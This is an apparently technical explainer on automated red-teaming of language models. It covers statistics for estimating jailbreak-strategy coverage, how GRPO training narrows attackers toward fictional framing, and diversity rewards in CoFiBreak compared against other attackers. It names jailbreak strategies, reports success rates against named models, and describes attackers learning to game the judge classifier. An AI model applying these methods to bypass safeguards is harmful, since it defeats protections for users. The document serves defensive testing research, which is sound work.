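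When a test finds few rare strategies, a single labelling error can change Chao1 much more than the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the judge had mislabelled one of the two attacks from a strategy seen twice, assigning it to a common strategy. Five strategies would then appear once and only one twice. The estimated chance of a new strategy (Good-Turing) would rise from 2% to 2.5%, but the estimated total number of strategies (Chao1) would jump from 16 to 24.5.

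Even that figure is a best guess, and a cautious tester would want an upper bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* provides one for AI failures in general. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it during the test. In one experiment, the 95% bound held at least 95% of the time throughout. Bounds derived from Good-Turing held in every trial, which suggests they were wider than necessary. The new bound also remained valid when a session contained several failures, and when a program identified new failures by comparing descriptions instead of using fixed categories. Both features would help in red teaming, where one conversation often combines strategies and no taxonomy is complete.

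### Why a collapsed attacker appears complete

The collapsed attacker's 200 successes would contain about 127 uses of fictional framing, 40 of topic drift and 33 of splitting. No strategy appears only once, so Good-Turing gives a 0% chance of finding a new strategy and Chao1 estimates three strategies in all. The test would appear complete even if posing as a professional, which the attacker never does, would succeed in 40% of attempts against this target, because the data and both estimates would be the same.

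The estimates are correct about the collapsed attacker, whose next success will almost certainly use one of the same three strategies. They give no information about strategies that the attacker cannot or does not write. Böhme states the equivalent limit for software, where he measures a fuzzer's effectiveness by the number of species within its own search space. Mistaking the estimates for coverage of all strategies is especially damaging in red teaming, because a collapsed attacker then scores higher. The attacker with 12 strategies has an estimated coverage of 75%, and the collapsed one has 100%.

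The formulas also assume that every attack is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Many attackers violate this by design. X-Teaming's planner, for instance, avoids repeating its earlier plans. If it writes ten plans with ten different strategies and all of them succeed, every strategy appears once. Good-Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next will be new, and Chao1, which uses S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 when no strategy appears twice, estimates 55 in all. But the planner might be unable to produce an eleventh. An attacker that keeps returning to whatever worked last produces the opposite error, since the repeats make its repertoire look smaller than it is.

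Böhme's fuzzer was also adaptive, and the estimates still improved with more data. But fuzzers produce far more data. Google's fuzzing service was already generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote, while a red-teaming run might produce a few thousand conversations. Researchers are still studying how reliable these estimators are even for fuzzing, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess this.

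A tester can restore much of the independence between conversations by clearing the attacker's memory after each one, leaving its model unchanged during the test, and drawing intents at random. The estimates would then describe the attacker more reliably, but they would still leave out strategies the attacker never uses.

### Comparing two attackers

A second attacker might find strategies that the first one cannot. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture, in which they mark the animals they catch, release them, and count the marked ones in a later catch. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software, in which a review team finds vulnerabilities but leaves them in place, and another team then searches the same code. The overlap between their findings indicates how many vulnerabilities both teams missed.

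Suppose one attacker succeeds with 12 strategies and another with 10, and they have 6 in common. The first attacker found 6 of the second one's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the strategies that work, the total is 12/0.6 = 20. Together the two attackers found 16 different strategies, so they missed an estimated 4.

The calculation is only valid if the second attacker is no more likely to find a strategy that the first one found than any other strategy. Automated attackers often don't meet this condition. If 40 strategies work but both attackers draw on the same 20, the formula will give about 20, half the true number. SEMA and CoFiBreak would be a poor pair because both start from Llama 3.1 8B and CoFiBreak's training follows SEMA's in several respects. Even attackers without a common origin will tend to find the same easy strategies, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

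Choosing attackers that differ as much as possible can instead make the estimate too high. If one attacker specializes in fiction and the other in splitting requests, they might share only 2 strategies, and the estimate would rise to 60 even if the true total were 25. The estimate is also sensitive to chance when the overlap is small. With one fewer shared strategy, the original estimate would have been 24 instead of 20.

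The comparison is still useful because part of the result doesn't depend on statistical assumptions. The first attacker found 12 strategies and the second found four others, so at least 16 exist and the first covered at most 75% of them. A single new strategy from a human tester would likewise show that the estimate of three from the collapsed attacker is too low.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* mentions another approach, in which developers plant vulnerabilities and measure how many the testers find. For a language model, developers could train a copy of the target to give in to, say, 20 known strategies. Planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so an attacker may find a different share of the weaknesses in the real target. But finding only 3 of the 20 would show that the attacker is narrow, even if its own successes gave a Good-Turing estimate of zero.

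## How training on success alone narrows an attacker

The five attackers in MT-JailBench use a language model that does not change between tests. Other teams train the attacker by rewarding it for successful attacks, which can make its attacks less varied as it improves.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained attackers this way in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). Their best attacker succeeded on about 90% of intents in conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, up from about 60% before training. But nearly all the samples the team read from another attacker, trained to send single messages, presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the intent.

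The team also tried co-training, in which attacker and target take turns learning, so that the target practices refusing whatever the attacker currently writes. The target's rate of harmful answers fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a set of older jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the attacker's narrow range left the target unprepared for other approaches.

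Tava then reproduced the narrowing with open models and looked for its cause in a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). Both studies use single-message attacks, so they are relevant to conversational attackers only indirectly, through the training method, which SEMA and CoFiBreak also use to train multi-turn attackers.

### How GRPO scores a group of attacks

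The method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model to do mathematics. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an output did better than expected. Earlier methods often trained a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. GRPO instead has the model write several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average.

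In Tava's studies, the attacker writes 16 attacks on one intent, and the judge gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. An attack's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The update makes attacks with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

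| Successes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

When only one attack in a group succeeds, training reinforces it very strongly. This matters most early in training, when successes are rare. The attacker learns nothing from a group in which every attack fails or every attack succeeds.

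The advantage doesn't depend on how much an attack resembles the others. Suppose 8 of the 16 attacks use fictional framing and 3 of those succeed, while only 1 of the other 8 does. The advantages of the fictional attacks add up to +2.31 and those of the rest to −2.31. The one success without fiction still gets +1.73, but the seven failures outweigh it if they use similar approaches. The next group will probably contain more fictional attacks, which will then make up more of the successes, and the next update will reinforce them again.

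Even when two strategies work equally well, the more common one can increase its lead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derived this in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* for an idealized learner that picks one of several outcomes directly. For attacks, let pᵢ be strategy i's share of the attacks and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its success rate minus the average success rate. The logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ then changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, so a strategy with a larger share gains more from the same advantage.

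Suppose two equally good strategies start with 20% and 10% of the attacks, and the other 70% never succeed. By the equation, when the useless attacks have shrunk to about 2%, the first strategy has 90% and the second 8%, so a lead of two to one has grown to about eleven to one. The gap widens only while there are less successful attacks to displace. If all the attacks succeeded equally often, every advantage would be zero and only chance would change the shares. A real attacker writes its text word by word, and different strategies share many words, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

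Perez and colleagues limited this narrowing with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Tava's training has a similar penalty, but its weight β is only 0.005. In the textbook version of this training, the ideal attacker's probability of writing an attack is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the attack's chance of success. At that weight, if one attack's chance of success is 10 percentage points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million. GRPO rescales the rewards, so this figure doesn't predict how Tava's attacker will behave, but a penalty that weak can't offer much protection.

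*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, in common settings with a weak penalty, even the ideal result of training is concentrated on a narrow range of outputs. A heavier penalty may not prevent this. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a penalty with twenty times the weight and still saw the attacker narrow, although much else in their training was different.

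### Measuring the loss in three runs

Tava defined attack diversity retention (ADR) to measure the narrowing. After every update, the attacker writes eight attacks on each of 26 intents that it doesn't train on. An intent's spread is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of its attacks, over all pairs. ADR is the sum of these spreads divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker, so an ADR of 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread.

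ADR compares separate attacks on the same intent, so it doesn't count a change of topic as variety. But it measures only how variety changes during training, so an attacker that was narrow before training and stayed just as narrow would score a perfect 1.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target Phi-4-mini, two fairly small open models with newer successors. The attacker's instructions contained no strategies and no examples, so it had to find its own. For each update it wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 intents. After every second attacker update, the target learned to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answers it had given. Each of three runs, with different random seeds, went through 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates. A separate set of attacks at the end gave these results:

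| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| ASR@1 before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| ASR@1 after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Tava scored these attacks against the original, untrained target, so the rise in success came only from changes in the attacker. By the last update, the attacker in every run could break each of the 26 intents at least once in eight attempts. A developer looking only at success rates would have seen the attacker improve steadily.

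ADR rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 in run 1 and 1.66 in run 2. Even late in training, run 1 climbed from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again. Because ADR fluctuated this much, the final figures depend on when training stopped. Tava ended training after seeing low values in all three runs at update 22, which may have made the final figures look worse than a fixed schedule would have. But a fourth run with the same co-training setup, in the second study, ended even lower, at 0.55, so the stopping decision probably doesn't explain the decline in ADR.

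The attacker converged mostly on fictional or hypothetical framing. A program assigned every attack to the closest of seven strategy descriptions. Between the first three updates and the last three, this framing rose from 6.9% to 74.3% of all attacks in one run, from 6.9% to 62.0% in another, and from 8.2% to 41.1% in the third.

Early in all three runs, the fiction framing made up a larger share of successes (18.4%, 14.5% and 10.5%) than of attacks. The larger this gap was, the more fiction the run ended with, but three runs could easily line up that way by chance.

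The runs lost about the same amount of diversity but ended with different mixes of strategies. At the last update, 79% of run 1's successes used fictional or hypothetical framing. In run 3, 32% used that framing and 30% used invented backstories, while most of the rest came from asking for the content in another format or trying to override the target's instructions. The effective number of strategies was about two in run 1 and about four in run 3, but the two runs had almost identical ADR, so ADR doesn't simply measure the number of strategies.

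### Six possible causes

For the second study, Tava ran three more versions of the training, called arms, for 24 iterations each, with one attacker update per iteration. One arm repeated the co-training. Another froze the target, so it never learned from the attacks. The third kept the co-training but halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller. Tava used them, along with the saved data from the first three runs, to test six explanations:

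- Target adaptation: the target learns to refuse more attacks, and the attacker is left with the few that still work.
- Success edge: some attacks work better against this target and judge from the outset, whatever training does.
- Reward reinforcement: each update makes recent successes more likely, so the next batch contains more of them.
- The row cap: an update uses at most 512 of the scored attacks, and the selection might favor some kinds.
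- Update size: a few very large updates push the attacker into a corner that it leaves only slowly.
- Measurement: ADR falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks, while the strategies stay as varied as before.

| | Co-trained target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
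| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed just as far, and sooner, against a target that never changed, so target adaptation can't be the main cause. Tava concludes that updating the target delays the narrowing by about six iterations but doesn't prevent it.

The delay is less certain than the narrowing. The co-trained arm was unusually varied at iteration 12, when the three earlier co-training runs were at only 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Each arm was run only once, and the co-trained and frozen arms already differed by 0.16 after two iterations with identical settings, before any target update. The target updates were also small, at about 12 optimization steps each, and heavier training might have had more effect.

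The half-rate arm seems to have kept its spread well at iteration 12, mainly because it had learned so little by then. When Tava compared the arms at similar success rates, its spread fell between those of the other two. Update size is also less likely to be the cause of the narrowing, since the half-rate arm had almost no large updates and still lost 30% of its spread by the end. The row cap had little effect, because the selected attacks were as varied as the full set they came from.

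Tava attributes most of the narrowing to the success edge and the reward. After each of the 72 attacker updates in the first three runs, Tava compared the successful attacks with all attacks on the same intents, and the successful ones were closer together every time. A random subset would on average be as spread out as the whole, so the successful attacks must share something associated with success. The 72 comparisons come from only three attackers, measured repeatedly, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent results.

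Attacks that resembled earlier successes also did better. Tava compared each attack with the most similar attack on the same intent from the previous iteration. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed over iterations 2 to 12, and 10 to 14 points more likely after that. The advantage was about the same whether or not the target had just been updated. The target's training evidently did little to weaken the attacks the attacker favored, so it remains unclear why the co-trained arm narrowed later than the frozen one.

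### How the attacker drops approaches that still work

In the co-trained arm, the most common opening (the first four words of an attack) accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and for 83% to 88% over the last four iterations. The attacker almost stopped using other openings, although attacks with them still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six iterations, compared with 62% for attacks with the most common one.

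GRPO's arithmetic accounts for this, because an opening that works half the time still loses probability if the common one works slightly more often. If 85% of attacks use the common opening and succeed 62% of the time, and the rest succeed 52% of the time, the overall success rate is 60.5% and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average advantage is then about +0.03 for the common opening and about −0.17 for the rest. Over iterations 17 to 21, Tava measured averages near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the rest.

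Somewhat earlier, over iterations 9 to 14, the push came mainly from positive advantages for attacks with the common opening. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a similar effect in models trained to reason. Training them only on words with zero or positive advantages reduced the randomness of their output most, while training only on words with zero or negative advantages kept it high.

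A few lucky successes early in training may have set the direction in which the attacks narrowed, but lone successes can't have driven the later narrowing on their own. When a group has exactly one success, that success carries an advantage of +3.87. Such groups supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates of the original runs. By the last three updates they supplied only 2% to 8%, and the attacks were still converging.

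The evidence that reward causes the narrowing is still incomplete, because Tava never measured whether an update made a given successful attack more probable. That would require scoring the same attacks before and after the update. An indirect check gave mixed results. If the reward drives the shift, a strategy that is overrepresented among the successes in one iteration should gain share in the next. In the first three runs, the correlation between overrepresentation and the next iteration's gain in share was only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. It was higher in the three new arms, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30, but each of those is again a single run.

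It is also unclear why the attacker has a higher success rate. The same classifier judged every attack in both studies, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. If it tends to label stories about crimes as usable instructions, the attacker may have learned to exploit the classifier instead of the target. Scoring the same attacks with a different judge would help show whether this happened.

### Convergence within a strategy

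In one of the first three runs, attacks with the same intent and strategy grew more alike while the mix of strategies became more even. Tava measured the mix with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the strategies' squared shares, which is 1 when there is only one strategy and 1/k when k strategies have equal shares. The index fell from 0.400 at the first update to 0.277 at the last, equivalent to going from 2.5 equally common strategies to 3.6. Over the same period, the average distance between attacks with the same intent and strategy fell from 0.208 to 0.130. A tester who sorted the attacks by strategy would have reported more variety, even though the fictional framings, for example, could have been turning into versions of one story.

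In the co-trained arm, attacks on different intents also became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.232 to 0.136. Tava infers that the attacker came to use much the same pattern for every request.

Tava also measured the distance between attacks by the three-word sequences they shared, but this measure did not detect the narrowing. The distance stayed within 4% of its starting value in every arm. Attacks on the same intent shared few such sequences to begin with, so the distance was already near its maximum.

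ADR has a weakness too, because longer attacks tend to have closer embeddings even without training. In the first study, pairs of short attacks by the untrained attacker were 0.24 to 0.26 apart, and pairs of long ones were 0.20 to 0.21 apart. Training made attacks longer, from an average of 221 characters to between 311 and 418 in the second study, depending on the arm.

To correct for this, Tava compared only attacks of similar length:

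| Arm | ADR at iteration 24 | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Frozen target | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Half learning rate | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Length seems to explain almost half of the fall with the half learning rate, but only about a tenth with the frozen target. The adjustment is rough because most pairs of attacks after training belong to the longest group, which has no upper limit on length. In the first study, a similar correction raised the final ADR values from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. With that correction, the three runs would not have met the standard Tava set in advance, which required the whole 95% interval for ADR to lie below 0.75, but by the best estimate they would still have lost more than a quarter of their spread.

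All of these distances come from one embedding model, which also assigned the strategy labels in the first study. Another embedding model, or people sorting a sample by hand, could show how much of the fall in ADR is a loss of what people would recognize as distinct strategies. Most of the analyses are also exploratory, because Tava specified only the ADR comparisons up to iteration 12 before starting. Tava extended the runs to 24 iterations after those results were known, so the finding that the co-trained and frozen arms converge needs to be replicated with more seeds.

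### Why more random wording doesn't restore variety

An obvious remedy is to keep the attacker's word choice random. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways, both based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. They trained three single-message attackers that differed only in their treatment of entropy.

One of these attackers earned a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of an attack, where the team thought the strategy takes shape. The bonus was hard to tune, because raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 turned the attacks into gibberish. At 0.1, the average distance between attacks on the same intent rose from 0.30 to 0.34, and the success rate dropped from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker now wrote about documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but nearly every attack still presented the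 request as part of a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

The other method rescales each token's contribution to the update so that gains and losses in entropy balance out. It kept entropy stable but barely changed the distance or the success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the narrowing happens at the level of strategies, so a remedy has to act at that level too, for example through the reward.

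Sinha and colleagues propose one such change, dividing an outcome's reward by how often it occurs in the group, so that common outcomes lose the advantage of being common. They tested it on tasks such as generating molecules, not on attacks. Success was the only reward in all six of Tava's runs, so the studies can't show whether a different reward would have kept the attacker varied. Song and colleagues tested that directly by adding rewards for variety to GRPO.

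## Rewarding an attacker for variety: CoFiBreak

For more than two years before CoFiBreak, researchers had been trying to train attackers for variety as well as success. The main attempts used single messages and produced more varied attacks, but some of the variety came from changes of topic, which don't help a tester who has already chosen the intents.

### Earlier rewards for difference

In reinforcement learning, a curiosity reward is extra reward for reaching situations the learner has not seen before. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues applied this idea to attackers in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They gave each new attack a higher reward the less it resembled all the earlier ones, measured by shared word sequences and by embeddings. A successful attack therefore earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it. They also tried a bonus for random wording,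 but that bonus alone raised variety only slightly, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues later found.

The curiosity reward made attacks more varied without lowering the success rate, at least against small models that are now obsolete. Against Llama 2 7B, the most carefully trained target, the attacker found 196 questions that drew a toxic reply according to a classifier. The published examples cast doubt on that number. In one, the target answered a question about being a doctor by pointing out that a language model can't become one, and the classifier gave that reply a 94% probability of being toxic. A reward for novelty may even encourage an attacker to collect such mistakes, since each of them is new.

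Hong and colleagues had to set the weight of the novelty rewards by hand. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which later took a similar approach, found that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues. The attacker also had no assigned intent, so it could earn the novelty reward by changing the topic.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker a goal and had it make several attempts in a row. From the second attempt on, part of the reward was one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. They measured similarity between embeddings after removing the part that depends on the goal, so that the comparison would mostly reflect style and tactics. They multiplied this diversity reward by the reward for success, so a novel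 attack that failed earned almost nothing.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, an attacker trained on success alone succeeded 96% of the time with a style diversity of 0.05. Hong's curiosity reward gave a 69% success rate and a diversity of 0.21, and the new method gave 79% and 0.48. But these rates count any reply that a moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply achieved the goal, the new method's success rate was only about 3%, because the attacker had largely learned to trigger the classifier regardless of the goal. Results also varied a good deal between training runs.

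A third approach changes the target instead of the reward. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically trained the target to refuse every attack found so far, then restarted the attacker from its original state. The old attacks no longer earned a reward, so the new attacker had to find others. Tava's co-training also updated the target, but its attacks still became less varied. Restarting may explain the difference, because each new attacker starts with the original attacker's variety and the final collection combines the attacks from all rounds.

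Yun and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that used the same training without it. They trained one copy of the target on each method's attacks, then tested each copy against the other method's attacks. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the baseline's attacks, while the baseline's attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on the new method's. This is strong evidence that the new method has wider coverage, though only for single messages and targets of up to 7 billion parameters.

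They also noticed that attacks could be far apart in embedding space and still concentrate on a few kinds of harm, such as invasions of privacy. So they measured variety by category of harm, which describes what an attacker asks for, not how it asks.

### Why the topic hides the strategy

Song and colleagues measured how much embeddings respond to intent and to strategy. They took 50 AdvBench intents and combined each with strategies from two published lists, five from their 397-entry dictionary and nine from a list of persuasion techniques. A language model wrote an attack for each combination. These are the average cosine similarities (one minus the cosine distance) between pairs of attacks:

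| Strategy list | Embedding model | Same intent, same strategy | Same intent, different strategy | Different intent, same strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 397-entry dictionary | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| 397-entry dictionary | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| Persuasion techniques | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| Persuasion techniques | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

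Changing the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the intent lowers it by 0.28 to 0.37. Two attacks that use different strategies on the same intent therefore look more alike than one script applied to two intents. One model wrote all the attacks, and its style may have made the strategies look more alike than they would in practice, but the difference between the two effects is large in every row.

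The remedy is to remove the part of each embedding that identifies the intent. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first reflecting the topic and the second the strategy. Two attacks on one topic with opposite strategies might be (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two attacks with one strategy on opposite topics might be (3, 1) and (−3, 1), with a similarity of −0.8. Deleting the first coordinate changes the first pair's similarity to −1 and the second pair's to 1, so the measure now reflects the strategy.

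In real embeddings, information about the topic is spread over many coordinates. The embeddings Song and colleagues used in training have 3,072 coordinates. They used a method called LEACE, which takes a set of attacks labelled by intent and adjusts their embeddings so that no linear predictor can recover the label. They first fitted LEACE on 104 intents with ten attacks each, then updated the directions it removes every 20 training steps as the attacks changed.

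This removal can leave some information about the intent in nonlinear form, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. It can also remove too much. If an attacker always used fiction for intents about violence and a professional role for intents about fraud, one could infer the intent from the strategy, and the method would erase part of a real difference in strategy.

### How the reward works

CoFiBreak builds on the training method of SEMA. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, first fine-tuned a model on attacks it had written itself, so that it would stop refusing the task, and then trained it with GRPO. The reward comes from the target's last reply, which a judge scores from 0 to 1 on three counts: whether it fits the intent, how harmful it is and how much detail it contains. The total is

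score = fit × (harm + detail) / 2.

Multiplying by the fit keeps the attacker from collecting harmful replies on some other subject, as Beutel's attacker did. SEMA succeeded in one attempt on 80.1% of AdvBench intents, averaged over three targets. Feng and colleagues list varied prompts among SEMA's advantages, but nothing in the reward encourages variety.

CoFiBreak keeps this score and adds three terms. GRPO turns each term into an advantage, and the attacker learns from the weighted sum:

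total = success + 0.7 × rare strategy + 0.21 × unlike its peers + 0.21 × unlike recent attacks.

An attack can earn the last three terms only if its score is above 0.45 and its messages are in the right format. A reply that fits the intent perfectly meets the score requirement if its harm and detail average more than 0.45, so partial successes can qualify. An attack that fails either condition gets zero for variety, however original it is.

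For the strategy term, a language model labels every message with any of the seven training categories that apply, including none. Gradual escalation, role and scene manipulation, and obfuscation are three of them. If a conversation opens with one strategy and uses another in its remaining four turns, its shares are 20% and 80%. Averaging the shares over all eligible attacks in the group gives the group's mix. With pₖ for the attack's share of strategy k and qₖ for the group's, the reward is

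−Σ pₖ ln qₖ − 0.3 × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The first part is large when the attack uses strategies that are rare in the group. The second is a small penalty for attacks that mix many strategies. Because the labels apply to single messages, an attacker can increase its reward by adding a rare strategy in one turn without giving up the one that works.

The peer term compares the content of attacks after removing the intent. It is one minus the similarity to the closest other eligible attack in the group. Without it, an attacker could use all seven strategies and still write the same story every time it chose fiction. The last term makes the same comparison with attacks from the previous 15 training steps, but averages over the 16 most similar. This discourages the attacker from reusing one script for different intents.

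### A group worked by hand

Training uses 28 attacks per intent, but six are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose attacks A, B and C use only fiction, D uses only gradual escalation, and all four pass the threshold. E and F rely on obfuscation and on asking for an unusual format, and both fail. Suppose also that this is the first training step, so there are no recent attacks to compare with and the last term is zero.

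The six scores average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.289, which gives D a success advantage of 0.1/0.289, or +0.35.

Fiction makes up 75% of the eligible attacks and escalation 25%. Each attack uses only one strategy, so the second part of the strategy reward is zero. The fictional attacks each get −ln 0.75 = 0.29, and D, the escalation attack, gets −ln 0.25 = 1.39. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, these rewards become −0.58 and +1.73.

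For content, suppose A and B are nearly the same story, with a similarity of 0.9, while C's closest match is 0.5 and D's is 0.1. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and standardizing them gives the fifth column:

| Attack | Score | Success | Rare strategy | Unlike its peers | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fiction | 0.9 | +1.04 | −0.58 | −0.90 | +0.45 |
| B: fiction, almost the same story | 0.8 | +0.69 | −0.58 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
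| C: fiction, another story | 0.8 | +0.69 | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| D: gradual escalation | 0.7 | +0.35 | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.88 |
| E: obfuscation | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| F: unusual format | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |

An attacker trained on success alone would have learned the most from A and the least from D among the four successes. With the variety reward, it learns by far the most from D and very little from B, which adds almost nothing to A. This counteracts the drift towards one common opening that Tava observed.

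The threshold matters for E and F because each uses a strategy that appears nowhere else in the group. Without the threshold, the strategy term alone would add 0.70 to each total and halve the penalty. An attacker could then reduce its penalty for failed attacks by using unusual strategies.

### Ten attackers compared

Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak with Llama 3.1 8B as both attacker and target, then compared it with nine other attack methods. Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming also appeared in earlier comparisons. GOAT is a prompted attacker that picks from a fixed list of strategies as the conversation goes on. ADV-LLM, Jailbreak-R1 and AutoDAN-Turbo write single messages. SEMA and TROJail use reinforcement learning on whole conversations.

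*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker that reads each reply before writing the next message. It rewards the attacker for the harmfulness of the final reply and adds two smaller rewards for earlier turns, neither of which is for variety. The first drops to zero when the target refuses, which teaches the attacker not to be too blunt too early. The second grows as the replies come closer to the attack's intent.

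Diversity here is half the cosine distance between messages that different conversations send at the same turn, averaged over all pairs after removing the intent. An attacker that always sent the same messages would score 0. The results on AdvBench, with success rates in percent over ten attempts, are:

| Attacker | Diversity | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 0.3633 | 98.8 | 71.0 | 20.0 |
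| TROJail | 0.3402 | 65.8 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Crescendo | 0.2587 | 85.8 | 36.0 | 17.7 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.2433 | 86.3 | 24.0 | 4.2 |
| GOAT | 0.2231 | 55.2 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| ActorAttack | 0.2103 | 28.1 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| X-Teaming | 0.2087 | 90.4 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.1928 | 72.7 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| SEMA | 0.1741 | 97.1 | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| ADV-LLM | 0.0042 | 93.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

CoFiBreak's attacks are about twice as diverse as SEMA's and succeed slightly more often on Llama. CoFiBreak also writes an attack in 0.05 seconds on a local machine, compared with 2.6 seconds for Crescendo and 7.6 for X-Teaming.

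SEMA is the most informative comparison because it shares CoFiBreak's base model, training intents and success score. On HarmBench, which neither was trained on, the benefit of variety appears mainly over repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA leads by 79.8% to 69.8% in one attempt, but both reach 98.7% in ten. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, SEMA leads by 47.8% to 45.3% in one attempt, but CoFiBreak leads by 89.9% to 87.4% in ten. An attacker that spreads its attempts over several strategies succeeds less often on the first try but makes up the difference over repeated attempts, as the even mix did in the three-strategy example.

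On AdvBench, SEMA still beats CoFiBreak against GPT-5-mini, both in one attempt (6.5% to 3.8%) and in ten (26.9% to 20.0%), and it is about one point ahead against Gemini. Four fifths of the AdvBench intents were also in the training set of CoFiBreak, SEMA and TROJail, which put the prompted attackers at a disadvantage.

The comparison is less fair to attackers that adapt to the target. Song and colleagues collected each attacker's messages in conversations with one model and replayed them unchanged against the others. This doesn't disadvantage CoFiBreak and SEMA, which never use the target's replies. But it prevents Crescendo and TROJail from adapting to each new target, which is their main strength, and both might have done better in live conversations with Claude or GPT-5-mini.

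TROJail also ran on a 3-billion-parameter attacker, less than half the size of CoFiBreak's. When Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak on a model of that size, it succeeded in 44.0% of attempts on a sample of 30 HarmBench intents. TROJail succeeded on 61.6% of the full 159 in one attempt. The two were about equal on the same measure of variety (here without removing the intent), at 0.224 and 0.219. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but CoFiBreak's large lead over TROJail in success may be due in good part to its bigger model.

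### What a narrow attacker would have missed

On AdvBench, SEMA breaks 24.4% of intents on Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.9% on GPT-5-mini in ten attempts, so a developer who tested only with SEMA would conclude that the two models are about equally robust. CoFiBreak breaks 71.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.0% on GPT-5-mini. The pattern is similar on HarmBench, where SEMA breaks 24.5% and 23.3%, and CoFiBreak breaks 52.8% and 35.2%. All these targets now have successors, but the results show how much a comparison between models can depend on the strategies the attacker tends to use.

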